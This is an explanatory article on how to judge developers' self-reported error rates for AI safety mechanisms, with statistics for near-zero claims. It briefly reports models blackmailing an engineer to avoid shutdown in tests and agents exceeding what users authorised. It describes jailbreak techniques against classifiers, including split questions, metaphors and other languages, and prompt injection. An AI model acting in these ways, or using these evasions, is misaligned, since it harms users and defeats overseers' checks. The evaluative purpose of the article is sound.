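# Judging self-reported results for new AI safety mechanisms: trial counts, false positives and independent replication

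## What developers report about a new safety mechanism

A safety mechanism is anything that developers add to an AI system, or train into it, to prevent harmful or unintended behaviour. Most current ones are designed for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, or for the agents that companies build from those models to run commands, edit files and browse the web on a user's behalf. The first evidence that a new mechanism works nearly always comes from its developers, in a paper, a blog post or a product announcement. The reported error rates are often at or near zero. Outsiders must decide how far to believe these figures, usually without access to the system.

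### Kinds of safety mechanism

Developers create some safety mechanisms by training the desired behaviour into the model rather than adding a separate component. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported that models from across the industry sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training methods that Anthropic developed in response. One dataset contained conversations in which a user asks Claude for advice about an ethical dilemma. Other material included stories about AIs that behave well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how it wants the model to behave. In a shorter account of the same work, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96%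 of the time in these tests, and that every model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has scored zero.

Other mechanisms leave the model unchanged and monitor its inputs and outputs. A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that scores how likely a text is to be harmful. A probe does a similar job with much less computation, because it applies a simple formula to the main model's activations, the internal numbers the model already computes as it writes an answer.

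The main published case is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that the developers began with a list of allowed and forbidden content (recipes for mustard are allowed, recipes for mustard gas are not). They had Claude generate many example prompts and answers from that list, varied the language and style, and trained one classifier on the results to check users' inputs and another to check the model's outputs. Attackers found ways round these classifiers by scattering pieces of a harmful question through harmless text, or by having the model answer in metaphors that looked innocent without the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a successor that evaluates question and answer together.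 A probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score passes a set level, the exchange goes to a larger classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system decides whether to refuse by combining the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. In a month of tests on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier. The probe can be set to flag exchanges readily, because a false alarm at that stage leads only to a second check.

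A permission gate approves or blocks an agent's actions before they run. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each command or file change. They approved 93% of these requests, which suggests that many had stopped reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a replacement. File reads and edits inside the project go ahead unchecked, while shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, it reconsiders using written reasoning. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to approve an action. In August 2026 Anthropic made this gate the default for new sessions on several of its plans. *AgentTrust*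 (Yang, 2026) presents a simpler gate that an independent researcher built mainly from 170 hand-written rules.

### Outcomes and error rates

A test of any of these mechanisms comes down to counting trials. A trial is one test whose outcome enters the count once; it may be a prompt, a response, a task or a whole campaign of attacks. When the mechanism's job is to flag harmful cases, each trial lands in one of four cells. Suppose that a filter reads 1,000 requests, 50 of them harmful:

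| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 45 caught | 5 misses (false negatives) | 50 |
| Harmless | 19 false positives | 931 correctly passed | 950 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

Several different percentages come out of this one table, and they are easy to confuse.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | misses divided by all harmful cases | 5 of 50, or 10% |
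| False-positive rate | false positives divided by all harmless cases | 19 of 950, or 2% |
| Flag rate | share of all traffic that the mechanism flags, rightly or wrongly | 64 of 1,000, or 6.4% |
| Precision | share of flagged cases that are truly harmful | 45 of 64, or about 70% |
| Base rate | share of harmful cases in the traffic | 50 of 1,000, or 5% |

In the example, 30% of the people the filter stops have done nothing wrong, even though its false-positive rate is only 2%. The 2% is the filter's 19 mistakes as a share of everyone who did nothing wrong, while the 30% is the same 19 mistakes as a share of everyone it stopped. If a developer publishes only one of these figures, readers can't work out the other without the base rate.

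Published reports also define these terms differently. Cunningham and colleagues define the flag rate as the share of queries that the system refuses, 0.05% in their test on real traffic, so the 5.5% that the probe flags for a second look do not count. Yang's gate can allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it for review. An action still runs after a warning, but Yang scores a warning on a harmless action as a false positive and a warning on an action that deserved a block as a miss. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, separates the share of attacks that get past the defence from the share that end in a harmful answer. The two can differ widely because the model may refuse an attack that gets past the defence.

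Most mechanisms produce a score and flag anything above a threshold. If the filter in the example flags every request that scores over 0.5, raising the threshold to 0.8 might cut the false positives from 19 to 4 and increase the misses from 5 to 12. Any pair of error rates therefore describes only one setting. A developer can reduce either rate to zero by letting the other rise, and Yang's comparison of rival gates includes both extremes. A list of 50 forbidden text patterns raised no false alarms but missed 88.4% of the dangerous actions. NeMo Guardrails, an Nvidia toolkit that Yang adapted to this use, missed none of them but flagged 96.2% of the harmless actions.

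Anthropic's gate shows the same trade-off within one product. The quick first check wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 actions sampled from the company's own staff, and it missed 6.6% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised. Adding the slower second check cut the false-positive rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%, or nine of the 52 actions. The earlier 6.6% would be 3.4 actions, so it cannot be a plain count from a single run and may be an average over several.

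To compare classifiers fairly, Cunningham and colleagues adjusted each one's threshold until it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, then compared how many attacks each one missed. A miss rate is hard to compare with others unless the report says how the developers set the threshold.

Latency is the extra time a mechanism adds. Wang and colleagues compute it as the average response time with the mechanism minus the average without it. If answers take 800 milliseconds on average without a filter and 812 with one, the latency is 12 milliseconds. They complain that evaluations often focus on blocked attacks and overlook latency and false positives.

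### An invented claim

This example is invented, but developers often make claims like it. A developer announces a new chatbot filter. In the developer's tests, the filter caught all 120 harmful requests, flagged none of the 200 benign ones and added 12 milliseconds of latency.

Both error cells in the outcome table are empty, so the miss rate and the false-positive rate are zero and the precision is 100%. The developer set the base rate of 37.5% (120 of 320) by choosing the test cases, so it is not evidence of the rate in a working chatbot's traffic. The same is true of real test sets. Yang made 344 of 630 scenarios dangerous, and explains that this is far more than a gate would meet in use because the test was meant to stress its blocking.

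The invented claim could be entirely accurate and still leave these questions open:

- Who wrote the 320 requests, and did the team adjust the filter or its threshold after seeing how it did on them?
- Are the 120 harmful requests separate attacks, or a dozen attacks with ten wordings each?
- How often could the filter fail in the long run and still, by luck, make no mistakes in a test of this size?
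- Who or what decided that each request was harmful, and that the filter had caught it? The chatbot might have refused some of the 120 without any filter.
- Were the 200 benign requests everyday small talk, or did they include awkward ones, such as a chemistry student's question about toxic gases?
- At the base rate of real traffic, how many of the filter's flags would be right?
- Is 12 milliseconds an average or a best case, on what hardware, and for requests of what length?
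- Did anyone who knew how the filter worked try to get past it?
- Has anyone outside the team obtained the same result, either by running the developer's own materials again (a reproduction) or by testing the claim with new data, a new implementation or a new team (a replication)?

### Why developers test their own mechanisms

The developer's figures come first, and often stay the only ones, for ordinary reasons. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic does not publish, so nobody else can run it without the company's help. The refusal figure came from a month of customers' conversations. Testing also costs money. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a jailbreak of the first version that worked on every test question, and it paid 1,053 people to test its agent gate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* was published at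 ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, but conference reviewers judge the manuscript and do not normally repeat the experiments.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that third-party evaluators depend on developers for access to prominent models and consent to test them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues for placing evaluators inside AI companies, partly because some risks depend on internal systems and practices. Access is less of an obstacle for small open projects. Yang, for example, released the gate, scenarios, labels and test scripts, and invited others to dispute the labels.

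When a developer reports its own results, one organisation builds the mechanism, tunes it, tests it and chooses what to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this a structural conflict of interest. A company that competes on capability and speed also judges whether its own precautions are good enough, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow the scope of a test or approve a release early. Even without such pressure, choices that seem reasonable to the people making them can produce a misleading result.

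Yang is unusually open about this problem and calls it "self-refereeing": authors who develop a system and its benchmark together tend to build the system's strengths into the benchmark. To guard against it, Yang assembled the 630 scenarios after freezing the rules, but when one of them exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the scenario in the test. The resulting accuracy of 96.7% measures the gate after Yang had corrected it on the same cases, as Yang acknowledges, and probably overstates how well it would do on new ones. Yang also configured the rival systems, including the version of NeMo Guardrails that did so badly.

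Large laboratories make similar choices. In one experiment, Cunningham and colleagues combined the scores of pairs of classifiers and chose the weights for each pair that let the fewest attacks through on the test set, which biases the results in favour of the combinations. The bias is probably slight for their best pair, a probe and a small classifier, because equal weights did almost as well. In earlier work on probes that need little compute, Anthropic warned readers to wait for adaptive red-teaming, in which attackers adjust to the defence, before accepting its performance figures.

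The problem is worse for trained behaviour, because training can improve the test score without improving much else. Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of scenarios that resembled their blackmail test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on good responses to them. The rate of misaligned behaviour, averaged over three such tests, fell from 22% to about 3% with the best version of the data, and to about 1% with more of it. But the training did not reduce misaligned behaviour on a held-out set of test cases, which the team had not used to build or tune the method. They consider the approach risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect while leaving most of it in place. Two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were trained on scenarios of this kind. Haiku 4.5 is the first model in Anthropic's run of perfect scores, so its score of zero is weaker evidence than that of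 Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

Developers also choose the comparison. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the gate with human reviewers. Paid testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, and the gate blocked 937 of the same 1,053. This test is much larger than the earlier one, which had 52 actions, and the gap is hard to explain away. However, the testers worked in an environment set up for the study, and people may take more care with their own code. The gate had earlier missed 17% of real, overeager actions, and the announcement gives no new figure for actions of this kind. Some of its other results come from outside firms, but Anthropic commissioned one of them, Trajectory Labs, to run its evaluation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* classes contractors as second parties and reserves the term "third party" for evaluators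 with no commercial ties to the developer.

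## Checking what was counted and how the tests were chosen

A published error rate is a fraction, so readers should first find the number of errors and the number of trials in which an error could have occurred. They also need to know what counts as one trial, because the same test can produce different fractions depending on whether the developer counts prompts, responses or whole attacks. The invented filter caught 120 of 120 harmful requests, which gives both numbers but leaves unclear what counted as a trial. If the developer sent 40 requests three times each, the filter faced only 40 different requests.

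### Numerator, denominator and trial unit

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses an early example, the model card that Anthropic published for Claude 2 in July 2023. Anthropic tested the model on 328 held-out prompts, and the grader considered its response more harmful than a standard refusal on exactly four of them (1.2%). Because both counts are exact, Kaur could calculate a 95% confidence interval for the share of prompts, from 0.33% to 3.09%.

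However, Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. Chatbot users receive responses, so they would most like to know the rate per response. That rate is 0.24% (4 in 1,640) if each of the four prompts produced one harmful response, and 1.2% (20 in 1,640) if all five responses to each were harmful. Anthropic did mention that the model went wrong in about half of its responses to one of the four prompts, which narrows the range only a little. The range also assumes that one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count. If the grader judged each prompt on its average response, some of the other 324 prompts may have produced harmful responses too.

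The right unit for counting failures depends on the claim. The failure rate per response suits a claim about people who ask a question once, but if an attacker can ask repeatedly, the share of prompts that fail at least once is a better measure.

Kaur argues that when attackers adapt to the defence, the whole campaign should count as one trial. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adjusting each one to the last reply, has run only one trial. Counting every message separately makes the number of trials look far larger than it is.

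In the best-known result for Constitutional Classifiers++, Cunningham and colleagues report one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts by human red-teamers, people paid to attack the system. This ratio can't be read as a miss rate, because attempts and vulnerabilities are counted in different units. Each attempt is a single query, but a high-risk vulnerability is an attack strategy that worked on at least six of eight forbidden questions, drawing out at least half as much detail as an undefended model would give. A red-teamer may send thousands of queries while developing one such strategy, and a strategy that worked on five questions isn't counted at all.

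The paper uses the ratio to compare versions of the system that received different amounts of testing. This is reasonable, but the vulnerability counts are very small. Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries against the previous version. At that rate, they would have found one or two in 198,000 queries against the new version, so finding one is weak evidence of an improvement.

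### What developers currently report

Kaur also reviewed nine developer disclosures dated from 2023 to May 2025. They cover models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, including GPT-4, Gemini, Llama 3 and Claude Opus 4. Only one result in all nine gave an exact numerator and denominator for a yes-or-no harm rate. Kaur does not name it, though the Claude 2 figure fits the description. None of the documents gave the information needed to judge how closely repeated or similar trials were related.

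This finding is provisional. It comes from a July 2026 preprint by a single author, Kaur, in the research group of the security company APIsec. Kaur calls the review preliminary and leaves the full audit to a separate publication, so readers cannot yet check how each document was scored. The newest of the nine documents is also more than a year old.

Anthropic's recent reporting is more detailed in places. Developers usually release a model with a system card, a long document describing their tests of it. Anthropic (2026) publishes shorter summaries of its system cards on its Transparency Hub, and several include safety figures at or near zero. The table lists what Anthropic states in the summaries about five of these figures.

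| Model and result | Errors | Denominator | Attempts per case | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5: unsafe answers to harmful election requests | 0 | 300 requests | Not stated | None |
| Claude Haiku 5.5: refusals of legitimate election requests | 0.33%, no count | 300 requests | Not stated | "Within the margin of error" of the older model; no margin given |
| Claude Haiku 5.5: successful attacks by hidden instructions | "Fewer than 1 in 1,000" | 54 scenarios | 200 | None |
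| Claude Fable 5.1: successful attacks while using a computer | 2 | 2,800 attempts in 14 scenarios | 200 | None |
| Claude Opus 5.5: refusals of harmless questions about food, fitness and health | 0 | Not stated | Not stated | None |

The Fable 5.1 figure is the most useful because a reader can recalculate it in different units. Two of 2,800 attempts succeeded, or 0.07%. But they occurred in different scenarios, so an attacker eventually got through in two of the 14 scenarios, or 14%. Shade, an adaptive tool from the security firm Gray Swan, made the attacks. If Shade applies what it learns in one attempt to the next, each scenario is a single trial under Kaur's rule, and two failures in 14 is the fairer summary. Anthropic also warns that the gap between Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, which had five failures, is too small to distinguish from noise.

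The Opus 5.5 figure is the least useful because zero refusals might mean zero out of 20 questions or zero out of 2,000. Anthropic refers readers to the full system cards for its complete results, so a number missing from a summary is a reason to check the cards and doesn't prove that Anthropic withheld it. The cards' executive summaries are even vaguer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 states in its summary that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests" but gives no rate there.

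Comparisons between models can omit the actual false positive rates. Anthropic says in the Fable 5.1 system card that the model's safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Fable 5.2 followed on November 9, 2026 (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2*, 2026). According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1. None of these comparisons includes a baseline rate, so a 55% reduction could mean a fall from 2% to 0.9%, or from 0.02% to 0.009%.

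Exact counts take up little room. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes the newest card's finding that 13 of 16 participants in a biology exercise said they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without the model. This count measures how much the model helps and doesn't test a safety mechanism, but it includes the numerator, denominator and unit.

When a developer gives a percentage and a denominator, arithmetic can show whether the percentage counts requests or runs. Anthropic ran 61 harmful coding requests 10 times each on Haiku 5.5 and reports that the model refused 84.3%. That percentage of 61 is 51.4, which is not a whole number of requests, but 514 of the 610 runs is 84.3%, so the figure must be an average over runs. In another test, the model refused 82.6% of 112 harmful tasks, or 92.5 tasks. This is not a whole number either, so Anthropic probably ran or graded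 the tasks more than once, although it does not mention this in the summary.

### How many attempts each task allowed

A defence that withstands one attempt may still fail against a persistent attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, an attacker who gets 15 attempts has a 7.2% chance of succeeding. A developer could accurately report either figure for the same defence. The conversion is rough because real attempts are seldom independent.

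An average over repeated runs can hide how many requests a model does not reliably refuse. Haiku 5.5 was given each of the 61 coding requests 10 times and refused in 514 of the 610 runs. The 96 runs without a refusal must involve at least 10 different requests and could involve all 61, but the reported refusal rate is the same either way. A user who keeps trying would eventually get past a refusal on 10 requests in the first case and on all 61 in the second.

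Some tests account for repeated attempts in the score. One benchmark, from Gray Swan, the UK government's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read. The score is the chance that an attacker succeeds within a set number of attempts. Anthropic reports that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 7.1% of the time against Haiku 5.5, down from 83.2% against Haiku 4.5. The figure for Haiku 5.5 was 24.4% on tasks that the model carried out through a computer's screen.

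The same summary contains the much lower figure in the table, fewer than one success per 1,000 attempts on coding or computer-use tasks. The number of attempts explains only a small part of the difference. At one success per 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts is at most 1.5%, far below 24.4%. Most of the gap must come from the different attackers and scenarios in the two tests. A reader who saw only the lower figure would think the model was much more resistant to prompt injection.

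### Excluded and failed runs

Software tests often go wrong. A server times out, a grader returns an unreadable answer, or a conversation ends early. How developers treat these runs can change the result. Suppose the invented filter actually received 130 harmful requests and timed out on ten of them, and its developer left those out. The developer could truthfully report that the filter caught all 120 requests it processed. But if the chatbot answers whenever the filter times out, ten of the 130 harmful requests got through, a miss rate of 7.7%.

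A run that looks like a technical fault may be the kind of failure an attacker would exploit. During development, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could act as effective jailbreaks, and they warn that even a perfect classifier fails if the system around it has errors.

Their paper also uses a different kind of exclusion. Its count of red-teaming queries includes only those from users whose queries the classifier refused more than 5% of the time, because some participants might have been using their access for other purposes. This reduces the denominator, which makes the vulnerability rate look higher and the system look worse. But the classifier's own decisions helped determine who was counted, and a skilled attacker who rarely triggered the classifier would be left out.

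Another choice does favour the system. In a comparison based on about 7,000 recorded attacks, Cunningham and colleagues graded the harmfulness of each complete answer but counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point. The classifier reads an answer while the model is writing it, so a flag near the end could come after the attacker has received most of the harmful material. The researchers acknowledge that this may underestimate the rate of successful attacks. They also cut the recorded conversations to at most 20,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), so the comparison provides little evidence about attacks that depend on very long texts.

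The most important exclusion concerns successful attacks on an intermediate version of the system. The authors report that no single jailbreak in their bounty programme got answers to all eight questions in nearly as much detail as an undefended model would give. They add in a footnote that expert red-teamers working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this version, with substantial effort and automated tools. Both statements are accurate because the first covers only the programme, but anyone who reads only the main text would think this version stronger than the authors knew it to be.

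An exclusion is easier to trust if the developer chose the rule before seeing the results and published how many runs it removed, and harder to trust if the excluded runs are more likely than others to be failures.

### Where the test cases came from

People who write both a mechanism's training examples and its tests tend to reuse the same phrases, topics and tricks, and a filter can do well by recognising them. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this problem by testing only on attacks from red-teamers whose work had never entered the training data. Splitting the attacks by author is stricter than splitting them at random, because a random split could put one version of a person's trick in the training set and another in the test set.

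It also matters which models an automated attacker was trained against. For the test that produced fewer than one success per 1,000 attempts, Gray Swan trained the attacker against earlier Claude models. The attacker succeeded in 58% of attempts on coding tasks against Haiku 4.5 and almost never against Haiku 5.5. Haiku 5.5 is probably much more robust, as it also did far better on the other benchmark. But Anthropic does not list the earlier models that Gray Swan used for training. If Haiku 4.5 was one of them, the attacker was trained against it but not against Haiku 5.5, which would exaggerate the improvement.

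Test sets also change between releases. *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists three changes Anthropic made to its standard tests, including a new category for illegal and controlled substances. Mythos Preview gave harmless responses to 97.84% of harmful requests, 1.4 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.6. Unless Anthropic ran both models on the same set, part of the drop could come from the new questions. Anthropic attributes a slight decline between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 mainly to requests about illegal substances, so one category can move the overall figure.

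Many developers use public benchmarks instead of writing their own tests. Two of the most widely used are AdvBench, with 520 prompts, and HarmBench, with 400, both made up of requests that a model ought to refuse. Kaur compared them with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Comparing shared words and comparing numerical summaries of meaning gave similar results. Benchmark prompts had a similarity of 0.18 or 0.19 to one another but only about 0.06 to the real queries.

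This evidence supports only a narrow conclusion, because some of the gap is inevitable. Prompts on any one theme will resemble each other more than they resemble a broad mix of everyday chat. Kaur also describes the two benchmarks as partly redundant, which is hard to reconcile with another measurement in the paper that put them about as far from each other as from the real queries.

The larger limit, which Kaur states, is that the 9,089 queries represent ordinary use, while the benchmarks are meant to represent attacks. A benchmark could differ greatly from ordinary conversation and still resemble what real attackers send. Testing this would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none. The comparison therefore cannot show whether a mechanism with a low miss rate on AdvBench or HarmBench would also miss few real attacks.

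The same paper makes a logical point that is stronger than its measurements. A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for requests like those in the test. Suppose that the invented filter's 120 harmful requests were all in English and that the filter cannot recognise harmful requests in Welsh. It would still score 120 out of 120, and adding more English requests would not reveal the problem. Published attacks have exploited similar gaps in models by putting requests in the past tense, in another language, in code or inside a role-play. Kaur therefore recommends that developers also report how consistently a system responds to reworded requests, and how much worse it does on kinds of attack that are new to it.

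### When the threshold was set, and on which data

Choosing a filter's threshold usually requires data. Suppose the developer of the invented filter ran all 320 test requests through it before choosing. The highest score for a benign request was 0.41, and the lowest for a harmful one was 0.47. With a threshold of 0.44, the filter makes no errors of either kind on these requests. This result is a poor guide to future performance because the developer chose the threshold after seeing the test scores. The next benign request might score 0.45, and the filter would misclassify it as harmful.

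Choosing the best of many versions has a similar effect. A team might build 20 versions of a filter, each with a true miss rate of 5%, and test them all on the same 120 harmful requests. If the versions' errors are unrelated, there is about a 70% chance that at least one version will miss two requests or fewer. The team could then report a miss rate of 1.7% or less for a filter whose true rate is 5%. In practice, versions of one filter share many errors, which makes the effect smaller, but it still favours the developer.

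Researchers call this tuning on the test set. To prevent it, teams usually divide the data before starting. They train the mechanism on one part, use another to choose thresholds and other settings, and keep the rest as a held-out set for testing the finished mechanism. If they change anything after seeing the held-out results, they need new cases for the next test. Kaur also recommends that developers publicly register their sampling plans and decision criteria in advance, so that outsiders can see whether these changed later.

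Cunningham and colleagues followed this principle for the thresholds in their main comparison. They set these using WildChat conversations, so the test attacks had no influence. They therefore chose the 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, whereas they measured the 0.05% rate on new data from customers' conversations.

They were less strict about the weights for combining classifiers, which they tuned on the test attacks. But they adjusted only one number for each pair, using thousands of attacks, so chance is unlikely to have improved the results much. They also used the same evaluation data to compare training methods, numbers of model layers and lengths of the smoothing window, the stretch of text over which the probe averages its scores. A window of 16 tokens did about best, and they used that length. If they picked it from this comparison, they tuned more than the weights on the test attacks,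 and the best probe's reported attack success rate of about 1.4% is likely somewhat too low.

The evidence for the final system is stronger. It uses a new probe, trained for a different Claude model, and nearly equal weights. Human red-teamers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it. They could invent new attacks and adapt them to the system's responses, so their results do not depend on how well the weights fitted the earlier recordings. The tuning mainly weakens the paper's ranking of classifier combinations and has little bearing on the finding that no red-teamer in the programme produced a universal jailbreak for the final system.

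## How many trials a near-zero error claim needs

A perfect score in a small test is weak evidence for a very low error rate. Even if the developer of the invented filter counted every trial properly and tested only on held-out requests, a filter that misses 1% of harmful requests would still catch all 120 about 30% of the time. A reader can use the number of trials to calculate an upper limit on how often the filter is likely to miss, but the test can't show that it never misses.

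### The bound after zero errors

If a filter misses a share *p* of harmful requests, it catches any one of them with probability 1 − *p*. When the trials are independent, it catches all of *n* requests with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 120 requests, this probability is 30% if the true miss rate is 1%, 9% if it is 2%, and 0.2% if it is 5%. A perfect score on 120 requests therefore makes a miss rate of 5% very hard to believe, but a rate of 1% is still plausible.

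Statisticians usually draw the line where a perfect score would have a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This value of *p* is the 95% upper confidence bound, the highest error rate compatible with the result at that level of confidence. For the invented filter, 0 misses in 120 gives a bound of 2.47%, and 0 false positives in 200 gives 1.49%, so the filter might let through about one in 40 harmful requests and flag about one in 67 harmless ones.

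A shortcut called the rule of three gives almost the same answers. Taking logarithms of both sides of the equation gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. For the invented filter, this gives 3/120 = 2.5% and 3/200 = 1.5%. For 99% confidence, replacing 3 with 4.6 raises the bound on the miss rate from 2.5% to about 3.8%.

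Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Winkler, Smith and Fryback retell one of its examples in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002). An established contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan, causes serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 people. A report on a new agent describes 167 patients and no reactions. By the rule of three, that result is consistent with a risk of up to 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero.

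Safety tests of language models are often about this small. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that the commonly used sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that some researchers test on a subset of 40 or 50. After a perfect score, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.6% for 500 prompts and 7.2% for 40. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave no unsafe answers to 300 harmful election requests, which puts the bound just under 1% if each request counts as one trial.

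All these bounds assume that the trials are independent and resemble the cases the mechanism will handle. Ten rewordings of one request contain less information than ten separate requests, so the true bound is higher when trials are related.

Multiplying upper bounds can also mislead. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the product of several upper bounds is more pessimistic than 95% confidence requires. Suppose a request must pass two filters, each with 0 misses in 120 trials. Multiplying their upper bounds of about 2.5% gives 0.06%, which is overcautious if the filters fail independently. In practice, an attack that gets past one filter is likely to get past a similar one, so 0.06% could be far too optimistic.

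### Sample sizes, with and without errors

The rule of three works only when the test records no errors. Clopper and Pearson published a more general method in 1934. To find the upper bound, they look for the error rate at which the chance of seeing as few errors as the test did, or fewer, is 5%. After one error in *n* trials, for example, the equation is:

(1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) = 0.05

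The first term is the chance of no errors and the second is the chance of exactly one. Spreadsheets and statistical programs can solve the equation for any number of errors. If the hypothetical filter had flagged one of its 200 benign requests, its observed false-positive rate would be 0.5% and the upper bound would be 2.35%.

The same method shows how uncertain some published figures are. Anthropic's permission gate missed nine of 52 overeager actions, a rate of 17% with an upper bound of 28%. Attackers succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts to hijack Claude Fable 5.1 while it used a computer, which gives an upper bound of 0.22% per attempt. Counted by scenario, they succeeded in two of 14, which gives an upper bound of 39% per scenario.

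A developer can also work backwards from the claim to the number of trials. The table gives the fewest trials that can support each claim at 95% confidence. Kaur lists the same figures for tests without errors.

| Claimed error rate | Trials needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |
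| Below 0.001% | 299,572 | about 474,000 | about 630,000 |

Each tenfold reduction in the claimed rate requires ten times as many trials, and a single error raises the number needed by more than half. The invented filter has had too few trials to meet even the first row's requirement. Its developer would need to test 179 more harmful requests and 99 more benign ones, all without an error, to claim that both rates were below 1%.

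Developers should fix the number of trials before they start. Suppose a filter's true miss rate is exactly 0.1%, so a claim of "below 0.1%" would be false. The filter has a 5% chance of passing 2,995 trials without a miss. If the developer responds to a single miss by extending the test to 4,742 trials, and the filter passes if it has no further misses, its overall chance of passing rises to about 7.6%. Further extensions would raise it again.

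The table gives minimum trial counts, and a good mechanism may well fail a test of that size. A filter with a true miss rate of 0.05% is below 0.1%, but it would complete 2,995 trials without a miss only 22% of the time. Its developer should plan a larger test that allows a few misses.

### False certification

Kaur applies the same arithmetic to a model that ought to fail, and calls a clean result from such a model a false certification. If a model truly gives harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts like those in AdvBench, it has a 59.4% chance of completing the set of 520 without a harmful answer. The table shows this chance for tests of several sizes.

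| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 | 2,100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, so none is large enough for the two right-hand columns. A model with this harm rate has a 59.4% chance of passing. The chance that a model which passed has this harm rate is a different figure, because it also depends on how common such models are.

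Kaur disputes the conclusion some critics draw from figures like these, that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless, and the argument is persuasive for common failures. A clean run of 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely if a model's harm rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, so it should considerably change a reader's estimate of which rate is right. If the question is whether the rate is 0.1% or 0.05%, the clean run is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate. Between 0.001% and 0.0005%, the ratio is about 1.003, so the test provides almost no evidence.

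A single failure follows the opposite pattern. At the lowest rates, one harmful answer in 520 prompts nearly doubles the odds for the higher rate, because the tester would expect none at either rate. At 1%, the tester would expect about five, so seeing only one favours the lower rate.

The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who initially thinks a model is equally likely to have a given harm rate or half that rate, and who regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay. This regulator would need a clean run of 915 prompts, with no harmful results, if the higher rate is 1%, but 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. Kaur assumes that nobody could feasibly run more than 100,000 independent trials, and calculates that a clean result then cannot even double the odds in favour of safety when the harm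 rate is below about 0.0014%.

That ceiling is an assumption about budgets, and automated tests of small models have already exceeded it. It is more realistic for tests that use harmful requests, because finding 100,000 meaningfully different ones is harder than generating answers.

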